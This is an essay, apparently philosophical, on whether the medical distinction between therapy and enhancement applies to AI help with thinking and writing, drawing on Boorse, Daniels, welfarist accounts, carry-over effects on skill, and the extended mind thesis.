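# The boundary between therapy and enhancement, applied to AI help with thinking

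## The enhancement debate and the question AI raises

Medical ethics distinguishes therapy, which restores or maintains normal function in someone with a disease or impairment, from enhancement, which improves a capacity beyond what health requires. Doctors and philosophers developed the distinction for hormones, genes and drugs, and a similar question now comes up about software that helps people think.

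A woman recovering from a stroke knows what she wants to tell her landlord but loses the words when she tries to write them down, so she types fragments into a chatbot and it turns them into a letter. A healthy student gives the same chatbot an essay title and some notes, and it turns those into an essay. Does it matter that the woman is ill and the student is not?

Many writers on medical ethics would have expected it to. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by advisers to President George W. Bush, says the people who introduced the distinction wanted a way to tell acceptable uses of biomedical technology from dubious ones. On this view, therapy was always acceptable and enhancement was suspect until somebody had justified it. A working paper of the Council adds that the same technique can be either, depending largely on the person's starting condition.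 In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for one who only wants a competitive edge. By that reasoning the letter is therapy and the essay is enhancement, at least if software can be either. The literature on enhancement mostly reserves the word for biomedical interventions.

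Whether something is classified as therapy or enhancement affects who pays for it and who may use it. Insurers pay for treatment and mostly refuse to pay for enhancement, and doctors, who control access to prescription drugs, have traditionally understood their job as healing. The classification also changes how much risk seems tolerable. *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy*, a commentary in Nature (Greely, Sahakian, Harris and colleagues, 2008), describes a hypothetical drug that restores good thinking to people with severe dementia but causes serious medical harm in some of them. Doctors might accept that risk for those patients and reject it for a healthy person. Similar judgments could apply to the chatbot. A health service might pay for the stroke patient's writing software, and a university might let her use it in an exam while forbidding it to her classmates.

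Stroke is an easy case, but Sahakian, Bruhl and colleagues (2015) point out in *The impact of neuroscience on society* that it is much harder to say what counts as enhancement in people without a diagnosis. A jet-lagged traveller who takes a drug to think clearly is getting back to normal without having been ill. An older employee who wants to perform as she did in her twenties is also trying to regain something she once had. Many people who use a chatbot late in a long day are in much the same position as the traveller.

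The two users in the opening case differ in their purpose for writing as well as in their health. The stroke patient's letter is meant to get her landlord to do something, while the student's teacher set the essay so that the student would learn to write essays. Suppose instead that the student writes to a landlord, and the stroke patient uses the chatbot for a writing exercise from her speech therapist. Then the worry is about the patient, who may be missing practice she needs. A good part of the unease about the student's essay therefore seems to concern how the help affects a person's own ability, an effect researchers can measure in both sick and healthy people.

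### Where the debate came from

Growth hormone was the early test case. Until 1985, doctors relied on hormone from the pituitary glands of dead people and had little to spare for anyone but children whose bodies made too little of it. Drug companies then began to sell a version made in bacteria, and parents of healthy short children could ask for it too. The President's Council on Bioethics later wrote that once doctors have brought short people up to the average, people of average height become the short ones and have the same claim to injections.

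The issue arose with gene therapy before the technique had cured anybody. In 1989 the researcher W. French Anderson, who helped lead the first approved US trial a year later, proposed allowing gene transfer against serious disease but not to improve healthy people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is futile to set apart a class of "enhancement technologies" in this way, because developers can almost always point to a therapeutic use of the same technique.

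In the 2000s the argument moved to the brain. Neuroethics is the study of the ethics of understanding and altering the brain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuroethics* traces wide interest in the field to a meeting that the Dana Foundation organised in 2002. A common example is methylphenidate (Ritalin), a stimulant that doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and that many healthy students take to help them study.

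*Beyond Therapy*, by the President's Council on Bioethics, followed in 2003. The Council said that no earlier national bioethics commission had treated the subject. It found the line between therapy and enhancement a useful starting point but "finally inadequate to the moral analysis", because calling a use an enhancement does not settle whether it is good.

Five years later Greely and colleagues took a much friendlier view of enhancement. They cited a survey estimate that almost 7% of students at US universities had used prescription stimulants to study or to raise their grades, and that on some campuses up to 25% had done so in the past year. They argued for a presumption that mentally competent adults may use such drugs, which they put in the same general category as education, good health habits and information technology. But they also asked whether a given enhancer improves learning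 or only lifts a student's exam performance for a while. If the effect is only temporary, they thought, the exam would no longer measure what the student can do. That question is more pressing for chatbots than it was for pills, because a student who takes a stimulant still has to write the essay, whereas a chatbot can write it for them.

### What AI help covers and who uses it

AI can now help with most kinds of desk work. A person can ask a model a factual question, have it draft a letter or a computer program, or ask it for advice about a rash or a quarrel. Some systems also act as agents, carrying out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement from December 2026, describes assistants called dots that take on continuing responsibilities for ordinary subscribers. In one of its examples, a dot finds that a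 television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

The best recent figures for the United States come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them every day, including 4% who did so almost constantly. Around four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information, and 38% of those with jobs used them for work tasks. One in ten adults used them for emotional support. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so some people who never open a chatbot still get AI help.

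The Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 61% of adults under 30 ever use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. The share among all adults rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, but Pew reworded its question in the last year, so the most recent change is less certain.

OpenAI said in a briefing that ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers worldwide (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Illness cannot explain use on this scale. If the distinction between therapy and enhancement applies to AI at all, most of this help is enhancement.

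Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users also send about 50% more messages a day and use it for nearly twice as many kinds of work, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's data. The increase in messages alone doesn't show whether people have discovered more things the tool does well or have got out of the habit of working without it.

### Performance with the tool and without it

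To tell those possibilities apart, researchers need to measure both assisted performance (how well a person does a task with the drug or tool) and unassisted performance (how well the same person does it without). A study that reports only assisted performance can show that a tool is useful, but not whether the person's own ability has changed.

Education researchers drew this distinction long before chatbots. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, separated effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when the person works without it. They thought both depended on how mindfully the person worked with the technology. Perkins (1993) described effects *with* as amplifications of the user's powers and effects *of* as spin-offs.

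The modern equivalent of an effect *of* is the carry-over effect, which is the difference in later unassisted performance between people who had help and comparable people who did not. In an invented example, two similar groups each score 60 on a writing test. One group then gets an AI tool and scores 85 with it, while the other group only practises. After some weeks the researchers take the tool away and test everyone again. The group that had the tool scores 55, and the group that practised scores 65.

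Gain with help = 85 − 60 = 25

Carry-over effect = 55 − 65 = −10

Both numbers are correct, and an advertiser could quote one while a worried teacher quoted the other. The carry-over effect is also larger than the drop members of the AI group would notice in themselves, which is 5 points, from 60 to 55. The other 5 points are improvement they missed because they were not practising. If they had scored 62 at the end, they could truthfully have said their writing had improved, but the carry-over effect would still have been −3.

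The result depends on the comparison group. If people choose whether to use AI, those who struggle with a task may be more likely to use it, in which case part of the gap existed beforehand. Assigning people to groups at random addresses this, but researchers must still decide what the comparison group should do. In the example its members practised, which is a fair stand-in for a student who would otherwise have written the essay, but a poor one for an office worker who would never have attempted the task without AI. The result also depends on when people are tested. A test ten minutes after the tool is removed may detect only a temporary disruption, while a test a month later is better evidence of lasting ability.

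Carry-over effects can be positive. Someone who studies a chatbot's corrections may write better afterwards than someone who practised alone. *Is AI making us dumber?* (Rosen, 2026) reports research suggesting that tools that guide people may protect skills that answer-giving tools weaken. Help is substitution when it improves the result by doing the work, without improving the person's own ability. In the scores, this is a gain with help and a carry-over effect of zero or less.

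Substitution is narrower than cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task demands. Examples of offloading include writing a shopping list, using a calculator and requesting a first draft. Most offloading is harmless because people aren't trying to improve the ability involved, such as memorising phone numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless raises the prospect that offloading to AI could produce a "wide-ranging cognitive passivity" that harms individuals and whole societies. This is a conjecture about what happens when offloading extends to reasoning in general. Evidence for it would have to include negative carry-over effects on abilities that people have reason to keep.

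Which abilities those are depends on the task. Salomon and colleagues asked whether intelligence belongs to the individual or to the joint system of person and machine, and described a view for each answer. For the letter to the landlord, it seems right to judge the joint system, so the relevant score is 85. The teacher who set the essay wants to know the scores of 55 and 65. The unassisted score matters at least as much for the stroke patient's writing exercise as it does for the student, even though the patient's use of the chatbot is the one that looks like therapy.

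### Three questions for the evidence

The evidence on AI help bears on three questions. One is whether people who use AI while learning a skill end up less able than they would have been without it, and whether people who are already competent get worse. A skill here means a learned ability to do a particular kind of task, which people maintain by practice. The answer for students may not hold for surgeons or programmers, because a beginner has no skill to lose yet and an expert may have plenty in reserve.

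Another question is whether people become dependent on a drug or tool, meaning that they function worse without it than if they had never used it, or cannot readily stop using it. A negative carry-over effect is evidence that they function worse, but not that they find it hard to stop. To learn that, researchers have to look at what users do when they try to cut down or when the service fails.

The remaining question is whether people can judge what AI produces. An average of 85 with help might come from users who check every draft or from users who accept whatever appears, and their scores will look alike as long as the AI is right. To tell these users apart, researchers have to include tasks the AI gets wrong and count how often people notice. The answer matters most for AI agents. In the television example, the agent does the searching and reads the store policy, so the buyer only has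 to decide whether the refund request is right.

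## Three ways to draw the line between therapy and enhancement

Therapy restores "normal function", but a woman's memory can be normal for her age and still much worse than it was in her youth. Philosophers and doctors have tried to define the boundary more exactly by asking what is biologically typical of people like the patient, what properly belongs to medicine, or what makes a person's life go better. These accounts give the same answer for malaria and broken legs, so the useful tests are cases where their answers differ.

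### Normal function

The most exact account comes from the American philosopher Christopher Boorse. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, wanted to explain why medical reference books list some conditions as diseases and leave out others that are just as unwelcome. Being short may trouble a person more than a minor allergy does, yet only the allergy is a disease. Doctors also treat conditions that they do not regard as diseases, such as unwanted pregnancy. Boorse concluded that neither harm nor medical treatment makes a condition a disease, and he proposed a definition in four parts:

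- The reference class is a group of organisms with the same biological design. For people, it is an age group of one sex.
- A normal function of a part of the body is what that part typically contributes to survival and reproduction among members of the class.
- A person is healthy if every part is ready to perform all its normal functions, on typical occasions, with at least typical efficiency.
- A disease is an internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

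The words "at least" leave room for excellence, so a distance runner's unusually good heart is healthy. Readiness matters because a haemophiliac who never gets cut still has a disease. "Typical" refers to the middle of the range found in the reference class, and Boorse admits that the cutoff for disease, somewhere below the average, can only be set by convention. He also adds a clause about the environment that makes lung irritation from polluted air a disease even if everybody has it. His definition of health was the same in 2014, according to *Pathology as Reduced Efficiency* (2021). He did replace the word "disease" with "pathological condition", which he describes in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique* (2024) as broader and more accurate.

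Boorse meant his account to be free of value judgements. In his view, calling something a disease does not imply that anyone should treat it. *Normal Functioning and the Treatment/Enhancement Distinction* (2014) recounts how another philosopher, Norman Daniels, added a moral argument for treating disease in 1985 by extending John Rawls's theory of justice to health care.

*Health, Opportunity, and Universal Access* (2009) sketches an argument that starts from the premise that health is normal functioning for a person's reference class. Normal functioning makes a significant but limited contribution to protecting the opportunities a person can reasonably pursue, and disease reduces those opportunities. If a society owes its members fair equality of opportunity, it owes them care that maintains or restores normal functioning. In *Enhancement Uses of Medical Technology*, the bioethicist Eric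 Juengst explains that, on this view, health care should let people enjoy the part of their society's "normal opportunity range" that their skills and talents would open to them. A person with a modest gift for mathematics therefore has no claim to a drug that would make her brilliant, since illness is not what keeps her from being a mathematician.

Daniels, in *Normal Functioning and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction*, defines treatment as an intervention meant to prevent, cure or ease a condition that people view as a disease or disability, and enhancement as one that improves a condition they view as a normal function or feature of our species. By using the phrase "view as", Daniels lets public opinion help determine what counts as disease or normal function, a role Boorse had reserved for biology.

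### The aims of medicine

Another way to draw the line is the professional-domain account. As Juengst describes it, a treatment is anything that doctors and their patients agree is useful and proper, and an enhancement is anything outside a doctor's professional role. For example, physical therapy that a doctor prescribes to strengthen a muscle is treatment, while weightlifting under a coach to achieve a particular physique is enhancement, even if the muscle grows in the same way.

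Juengst describes this account but does not accept it as it stands. He thinks it gives little help to policymakers who need an upper limit on health care, because doctors can keep negotiating new work for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the health professions have long turned new problems into medical ones to suit the societies they serve. The account needs a view of what medicine is for before it can exclude anything on principle, and doctors hold several competing views.

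Juengst argued in *Can Enhancement Be Distinguished from Prevention in Genetic Medicine* (1997) that a line between prevention and enhancement can hold, but only for people who accept two "rather old-fashioned claims". The first is that some health problems are things in their own right, as real as the functions they disrupt. The second is that preventive genetic care should defend people against those things and should not alter their bodies to help them evade social injustice. On this view, medicine could protect a woman from a virus but should not lighten her skin to spare her from racism.

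This brings him close to a disease-based account, which counts an intervention as treatment only if it responds to a diagnosable problem. That rule is simple, and insurers already use something like it when they require a diagnosis before paying for cosmetic surgery. But Juengst concedes that doctors can easily coin new diseases.

### The chance of a good life

The philosophers Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane abandoned the contrast between therapy and enhancement. According to a book review from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, they defined an enhancement in 2011 as any change in a person's biology or psychology that makes a good life more likely in that person's circumstances. Therapy is therefore one kind of enhancement. Philosophers call this account welfarist because whether a change is an enhancement depends on the person's welfare. A drug that sharpens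 memory without improving anyone's life is not an enhancement, and a change that helps one person may not help another.

Boorse's example of short sight shows how the two theories differ. If short sight keeps a man out of the infantry, Boorse still calls it a disease, because a disease is a type of condition whose effect varies with a person's situation. A welfarist could say that it improved this man's chances of a good life, at least during the war.

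Savulescu concludes in a handbook chapter on enhancement that people have the same kind of moral obligation to enhance as they have to treat and prevent disease. Boorse's definition of disease, by contrast, does not settle what anyone ought to do.

Critics complain that the welfarist definition covers too much. The IEET reviewer points out that it could include nutrition, sports training, academic study and moral teaching, as well as all good medical practice. Erler and Forlini (2020), in *Neuroenhancement*, suggest that it builds an ethical judgement into the word "enhancement". If an enhancement must improve a person's prospects by definition, nobody can ask whether an enhancement is bad for that person. Hirsch (2025) doubts that the welfarist definition has given the debate the shared definition its authors wanted. Hirsch also quotes a version with "state" in place of "change", under which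 a good memory would be an enhancement even if the person was born with it.

### Four hard cases

A vaccine gives a healthy child a resistance that unvaccinated children lack. Roberts (2014), in *Treating the Enhancement Debate*, uses this as a counterexample to Daniels. Roberts argues that vaccination must be an enhancement because it improves a normal function, yet most people approve of it and it is sometimes compulsory. But the definition Roberts quotes from Daniels counts interventions meant to prevent disease as treatment, so the difficulty is that a vaccine fits the definition of both treatment and enhancement.

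Boorse distinguishes health from whatever promotes it. Someone with a mutation that made him immune to the common cold would be healthy more often than other people, but lacking that mutation is not a disease. By the same reasoning, a vaccine leaves a healthy child as healthy as she was but makes later illness less likely. Prevention can then be grouped with cure because both are directed at disease.

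That solution also admits many other interventions. Juengst (2021), in *"Prevention" and Human Gene Editing Governance*, calls improvements in normal traits that help people resist disease "preventive strengthening". Scientists who edit animals' genes for this purpose already compare their work to vaccination. An edit that increased muscle mass might help patients with muscular dystrophy, and healthy people might want it for their looks. Juengst's earlier view of medicine's aims would allow the vaccine, which defends the child against a virus, but exclude muscle added for looks. A welfarist can call the vaccine an enhancement without awkwardness, unless it does nothing for the child's prospects, perhaps because she would never be exposed to the disease.

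Eye surgery divides the accounts differently. Suppose a short-sighted patient has laser surgery and comes out with better than 20/20 vision, the usual standard for normal sight. Boorse counts short sight as a disease, so on his account the same operation is therapy until her sight reaches the typical range and enhancement beyond that. If a man with normal sight has the surgery to see more sharply, the whole gain is enhancement. On the professional-domain account, both operations are treatment if eye surgeons accept both as part of their work. A welfarist would ask how much the extra sharpness benefits each patient. It might help a pilot a great deal but make no noticeable difference to someone who spends her days reading.

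The third case is a healthy woman of 75 who forgets names she would have remembered at 30. Boorse compares her with other women of her age, so by his account she has no disease, and a drug that restored her memory to what it was at 30 would be an enhancement. He knew this conflicted with medical texts that list the losses of normal ageing as diseases, and he left it as an unsolved anomaly. Under his clause about the environment, the same forgetfulness would be a disease if pollution had caused it in every woman of 75, which makes the result odder.

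Kingma (2007), in *What Is It to Be Healthy*, asks what justifies Boorse's choice of reference classes. If heavy drinkers formed a reference class, a liver typical of heavy drinkers would count as healthy. Hardly anyone would accept that, but statistics alone do not explain why age can define a class when drinking cannot. Bostrom and Roache (2008), in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, imagine an intervention that gives an 80-year-old man the stamina, eyesight and reaction time he had in his twenties. They find it as natural to call this "therapy" as to call it "enhancement".

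Doctors could settle the matter by convention, for instance by recognising ordinary forgetfulness as a disorder, but they may not need to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regulators are likely to approve general cognitive enhancers only for patients with neurological diseases, and there is a high risk that people with normal ageing will then use them off-label. A welfarist can leave the woman's diagnosis open and ask how much the forgetting harms her life and how the drug would affect the rest of it.

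In *Human Growth Hormone and the Measure of Man*, published in The New Atlantis, Dov Fox adapts a case by the doctors David Allen and Norman Fost about two short boys. Nate and Carl are both nine and three standard deviations below the average height for their age. If heights follow a bell curve, about one boy in 740 is that short. Doctors predict that each will grow to five feet, and other children will tease them equally. A brain tumour has left Nate without enough growth hormone, whereas Carl has normal hormone levels and short parents.

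Boorse locates the difference inside the body. He describes two equally weak men who cannot lift a heavy weight. One is an ordinary man, and the other is a strong man with Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands fail. Only the second has a body part that works below typical efficiency, and Nate resembles him. Daniels can add that illness has cut Nate's opportunities below what his own endowment would have given him, while Carl's height is part of his endowment. Roberts thinks Daniels's definition is less clear about this than it seems. He discusses a similar pair of boys, both predicted to reach 160 centimetres, and says this is abnormally short for a man in a rich country, so treating the boy with short parents may not improve a "normal" feature.

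The professional boundary has changed even though boys like Carl are no different from before. When growth hormone was scarce, doctors kept it mainly for children who lacked it. The US Food and Drug Administration has since approved it for some very short children with no known deficiency, and specialists now see such families routinely. *Growth Promotion Ethics and the Challenge to Resist Cosmetic Endocrinology* (2017) calls for guidelines against treating the vast majority of short children. It reports that newer evidence challenges the assumptions that shortness is a disability, that extra height from the hormone relieves it, and that rising doses are safe for healthy children.

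This evidence matters most to a welfarist. If a few more inches would improve both boys' lives equally, they have equal claims to the injections. If being taller would improve neither boy's life, the injections are not an enhancement for Carl, and Nate's claim depends on whatever else the hormone does for him.

### Does the line have moral weight?

According to Fox, many bioethicists see no morally relevant difference between Nate and Carl. Neither boy is to blame for his height, and both have the same reason to want the hormone. Fox cites *From Chance to Choice*, which Daniels wrote with Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler, so Daniels takes the objection seriously even though his own theory favours Nate.

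Bostrom and Roache make a related complaint, that the line does not follow need or benefit. Their example can be illustrated with a scale like that of IQ, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A neurological disease lowers a woman's score from 130 to 115, and a cure returns it to 130. A man who has always scored 70 takes a drug that raises his score to 85. Both gain 15 points, but the cure is therapy and the drug is enhancement, even though the man is far worse off before and after. If therapy always came first, the woman would get help before him. Boorse might object that a score of 70 is itself a sign of disease, since he includes mental deficiency among the diseases found at the low end of a distribution. But that objection probably would not apply to a man who went from 80 to 95, and his claim to help still seems at least as strong as the woman's.

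*Ethical Issues in Enhancement* (2000) describes a case that raises another problem for the standard of normality. A piano tuner injures his hand, and after months of treatment his therapists have restored what they would usually consider normal function, but he can no longer tune pianos. He is cured by comparison with other people, but a defender of the normal-function account could measure him against his own earlier ability instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the account that does this within the species-typical range. The tuner would then have a claim to more treatment, but naturally gifted people would also have claims to a level of ability that health care does not offer anyone else.

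Another objection is that the line is vague. Bostrom and Roache see no medical or moral significance in a cut-off such as two standard deviations below average. They also ask whether a gene is a pathology if a fifth of the population carries it and it is associated with slightly lower intelligence. Boorse answers that the exact position of the line rarely matters, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. A vague line can still be real, just as a toddler is plainly not an adult even though nobody can name the day on which a child becomes one.

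This reply works well for malaria but less well for memory or attention, where ability varies by small degrees and many people are close to any cut-off. *Health, Naturalism, and Functional Efficiency* (2022) offers another reply, which keeps Boorse's biological approach but treats the levels at which parts of the body function as fundamental, and the choice of which levels to label pathological as secondary. This makes a vague line less of a problem for a theory of health, but it does little to help anyone who wants a great moral difference to begin at that line.

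Therapy and enhancement can still be distinguished when one technique, such as ankle surgery, serves both purposes. Drawing on Buchanan, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its November 2025 revision, replies that two uses of the same technology remain distinguishable and may call for different ethical responses.

Still, the claim that enhancement is wrong in itself is hard to defend. Roberts adapts Buchanan's example of people who live in a radioactive area, such as the outskirts of Chernobyl. A rule against enhancement would forbid a treatment that raised their resistance above the human norm, even though it would protect them from cancer.

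The better defences of the distinction are more modest. Daniels (1998), in *Negative and Positive Genetic Interventions*, says it is at best an imperfect guide to the services a society must provide and offers only "warning flags" about what is permissible. Juengst likewise thinks it marks the limit of what doctors must do, not what they may do. Surgeons, for example, may perform cosmetic operations or refuse to. A public insurer could therefore pay for Nate's hormone but not Carl's without implying that Carl's parents would be wrong to buy it.

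Even this modest position has critics. *Equality and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* finds a "troubling tension" in the model of equal opportunity in *From Chance to Choice*, and argues that neither of the reasons given there really justifies it. The insurer's strongest argument seems to be practical. An insurer needs a rule that many doctors can apply consistently, and they can test for a hormone deficiency far more easily than they can predict how much being short will harm a particular boy. That may justify the rule while money is limited, but it does not show that Nate needs or deserves the hormone more than Carl does. The line between therapy and enhancement is a rough way of keeping track of what matters morally, which is fairness, risk and scarce funds.

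### What AI help depends on under each account

If normal function is the test, whether AI help counts as therapy or enhancement depends on the user's starting point. For the stroke patient who uses a chatbot to find her words, it is therapy, because she has lost an ability typical of women her age. For the healthy student who uses it for an essay, it is enhancement. The same is true for a healthy man of 70 who finds words more slowly than he used to, provided he is typical of men his age. Boorse's account is of little use in assessing the fear that AI will weaken people's skills, because the functions he describes are biological. He remarks that a person who cannot play the violin has nothing wrong with him, and presumably neither does a person who has forgotten how to write an essay.

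If the aims of medicine are the test, whether AI help counts as therapy depends on the professional setting. Exercises with a chatbot are part of treatment when a speech therapist assigns them, but not when a student does them independently. If doctors began to prescribe chatbots for loneliness, that use could become therapy, as growth hormone did for boys like Carl. A hospital could use this rule to decide who pays and who is responsible, but the rule is less useful in a school or an office, where no doctor is involved.

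A welfarist judges AI help by its effect on the user's life. In the earlier invented example, the chatbot raised writing scores by 25 points, but students who had used it went on to score 10 points below those who had practised alone. Whether the students are better off overall depends partly on how often they will have to write without the chatbot. The welfarist definition covers only changes in a person's biology or psychology, so a finished essay on a screen may not qualify, and the same difficulty arises for any tool outside the body. However, losing a skill or coming to rely on a chatbot is a psychological change, and evidence about such changes could show that a chatbot did not enhance a student even though it improved the student's essays.

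## Whether a tool outside the head can be therapy or enhancement

Like the welfarist definition, some other definitions of enhancement fit chatbots badly, because most writers on the subject had drugs, genes and implants in mind. If "enhancement" keeps that biomedical meaning, a chatbot cannot enhance a student even if it helps her do better work, just as a taxi can get her somewhere sooner without making her a faster runner.

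Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, define the term broadly, as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities by improving "internal or external information processing systems". These capacities include perception, attention, understanding, memory and reasoning. Both a drug that acts on the brain and a computer on a desk can qualify. Bostrom and Sandberg think computing has produced the most dramatic advances so far.

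The choice of definition affects which rules and arguments apply to AI. Bostrom and Sandberg criticize existing policy for treating methods of enhancement differently, arguably without good reason. A university that bans study drugs as unfair has to explain why it allows chatbots if they count as enhancers. If they are only tools, the university can treat them like calculators, but anyone who applies the arguments about study drugs to chatbots has to show that those arguments still hold.

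Defenders of the biomedical meaning can argue that a change in the brain belongs to the person, while software belongs to a company that can switch it off. But changes to the brain can also start outside the body. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that learning to read alters how the brain processes language, and that education and similar methods often change the brain more permanently than drugs do. In one experiment they describe, rats given cognition-enhancing drugs and rats raised in stimulating surroundings both remembered better and showed similar changes in brain tissue.

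A change inside the head may also fail to be an enhancement. Shook, Galvagni and Giordano (2014), in *Cognitive enhancement kept within contexts*, argue that only performance on real-world tasks can show what an intervention has improved. They compare brain interventions to steroids, which add muscle but do not make anyone good at a sport without training in it.

Bostrom and Sandberg also require an enhancement to improve core capacities, not just a narrow skill. A program that only writes cover letters would not meet this condition, however good the letters are. A general chatbot that helps with reasoning and memory might meet it, but only if the reasoning it does counts as the user's own, which depends on where a person's mind ends.

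### The extended mind argument

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argued that a tool can be literally part of its user's mind. They begin with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. They also imagine a future player whose brain implant rotates images as fast as the computer does. Using the implant seems to be a kind of thinking, just as imagining the rotation is. Pressing the button involves the same sort of computation as using the implant, except that part of it happens outside the skull. Denying that it is thinking for that reason would assume the point in dispute.

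The button is useful because it is fast. The psychologists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that rotating a shape a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including 200 to select the button. They also found that players often rotate a shape on the screen to work out whether it will fit, and not only to put it in place.

Clark and Chalmers use such cases to derive what philosophers now call the parity principle. When part of the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it were done in the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking.

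A sceptic could accept this about mental processes but still say that beliefs and desires stay in the brain, so the next example concerns a belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he hears about the same exhibition, he looks up the address in it and also goes to 53rd Street.

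Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. They also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but walks to 51st Street because his notebook gives that address. Since the two men differ only in their notebooks, the difference in what they believe cannot be in their heads.

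They do not think that everything a person can look up is part of her mind. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a good candidate:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

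Clark and Chalmers consider the last condition arguable, since people may pick up beliefs without ever consciously accepting them, but they consider the other three crucial. Access need not be perfect. Somebody could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also damage Inga's memory, and she keeps her beliefs while she sleeps.

The best-known example of an extended mind is a man with a disease who uses a notebook to make up for what he has lost. The notebook doesn't repair his brain. *Enacting Media* describes it as substituting for what the brain does in healthy people, and contrasts this with a later version of the theory, in which tools matter because they complement the brain.

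### The case against extended minds

Critics object that a mind can depend on something without containing it. Otto's thinking also depends on his heart, which supplies his brain with blood, but nobody calls the heart part of his mind. Philosophers call this the difference between coupling and constitution. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) traces the dispute to the earliest responses to the theory, including work by Adams and Aizawa in 2001.

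Some critics hold a view called embedded cognition. As *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains, they accept that thinking relies heavily on the environment but deny that any of the environment is literally part of the mind. They can agree with the whole account of how Otto found the museum and still say that his memory is bad and that the notebook is a useful tool, not part of his memory.

A critic can also reverse the parity principle, starting from the intuition that a process in a notebook isn't thinking and concluding that the same process wouldn't be thinking inside the skull either. It is hard to choose between the two principles without first deciding whether minds can extend beyond the head, which is what the argument was meant to establish. Other critics argue that the marks in Otto's notebook mean "53rd Street" only because people read them that way, whereas Inga's memory seems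 to need no reader.

The philosopher Brie Gertler distinguishes two claims. The first is that a calculator a person always carries may be part of her system for processing information. The second, which Gertler considers more contentious, is that some of a person's beliefs can lie outside her brain. The objection about meaning seems to weaken the second claim more, because a calculator can help with a sum without holding anyone's beliefs.

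Clark and Chalmers thought their view might mean that interfering with someone's surroundings is sometimes as morally serious as interfering with the person. But people who reject the extended mind can reach nearly the same conclusion. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* argues that even if an AI system is only scaffolding for a person's reasoning, anyone who disrupts it needs a justification in proportion to what they cut off. How much Otto relies on his notebook matters more here than whether it is part of him. Taking it away would be cruel on either view, because he could no longer find his way around.

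### Whether a chatbot meets the conditions

Constant use is the easiest condition for a chatbot to meet, at least for the few people who use one almost constantly. Anyone with a phone and a connection can reach a chatbot in seconds, but most people often act without asking one, so for them the condition still fails. Clark and Chalmers thought that the Internet would probably fail on several counts unless the user was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting", which fairly describes some people who use chatbots now.

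Trust is a harder condition, because it isn't clear that a user ought to meet it. Otto does not check his notebook against other sources. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not automatically endorse what a language model produces, so a person who uses one well is consulting it rather than extending her mind into it. Awkwardly, this means that a user who accepts every answer comes closer to having an extended mind than a careful user, who probably ends up with better beliefs.

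A chatbot differs most from a notebook on the condition about past endorsement. Otto wrote down the museum's address himself after he had learned it. Suppose he replaces the notebook with a chatbot that stores his notes. When he asks for the address and the chatbot returns what he told it, nothing important has changed. Then he asks which exhibition he would enjoy, and it writes a paragraph recommending the sculpture. It would be strange to say that he already believed he would enjoy the sculpture. The paragraph did not exist before he asked, and a slightly different question might have led the chatbot to recommend the photographs.

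Clark and Chalmers were willing to consider dropping the condition, but that doesn't remove the difficulty. A belief has to be available to guide action before anyone looks it up, and an answer that a chatbot has yet to compose isn't available to guide anything yet. A chatbot's fresh answers are therefore poor candidates for extended belief. They might still be part of an extended process of reasoning, as might a calculator's results, which are also new to the user.

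The objection to counting a chatbot's work as part of a person's thought processes is that the chatbot does too much by itself. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) applies the extended mind thesis to AI systems that people use as cognitive tools and that do not act autonomously. Nyholm reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* (2023) that, in Vold's view, the more independently a system works, the less sense it makes to call it an extension of someone's mind. Chalmers suggested in a talk that ChatGPT might be too independent to qualify.

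That doubt is hard to reconcile with the original article, which allowed that a secretary, an accountant or a spouse might hold a person's beliefs, because a secretary is more independent than a chatbot. But a secretary who remembers her employer's appointments is only storing his information, and she adds content of her own if she writes his speeches. The doubt about ChatGPT makes more sense if the problem is that it contributes new content, and not simply that it runs without supervision.

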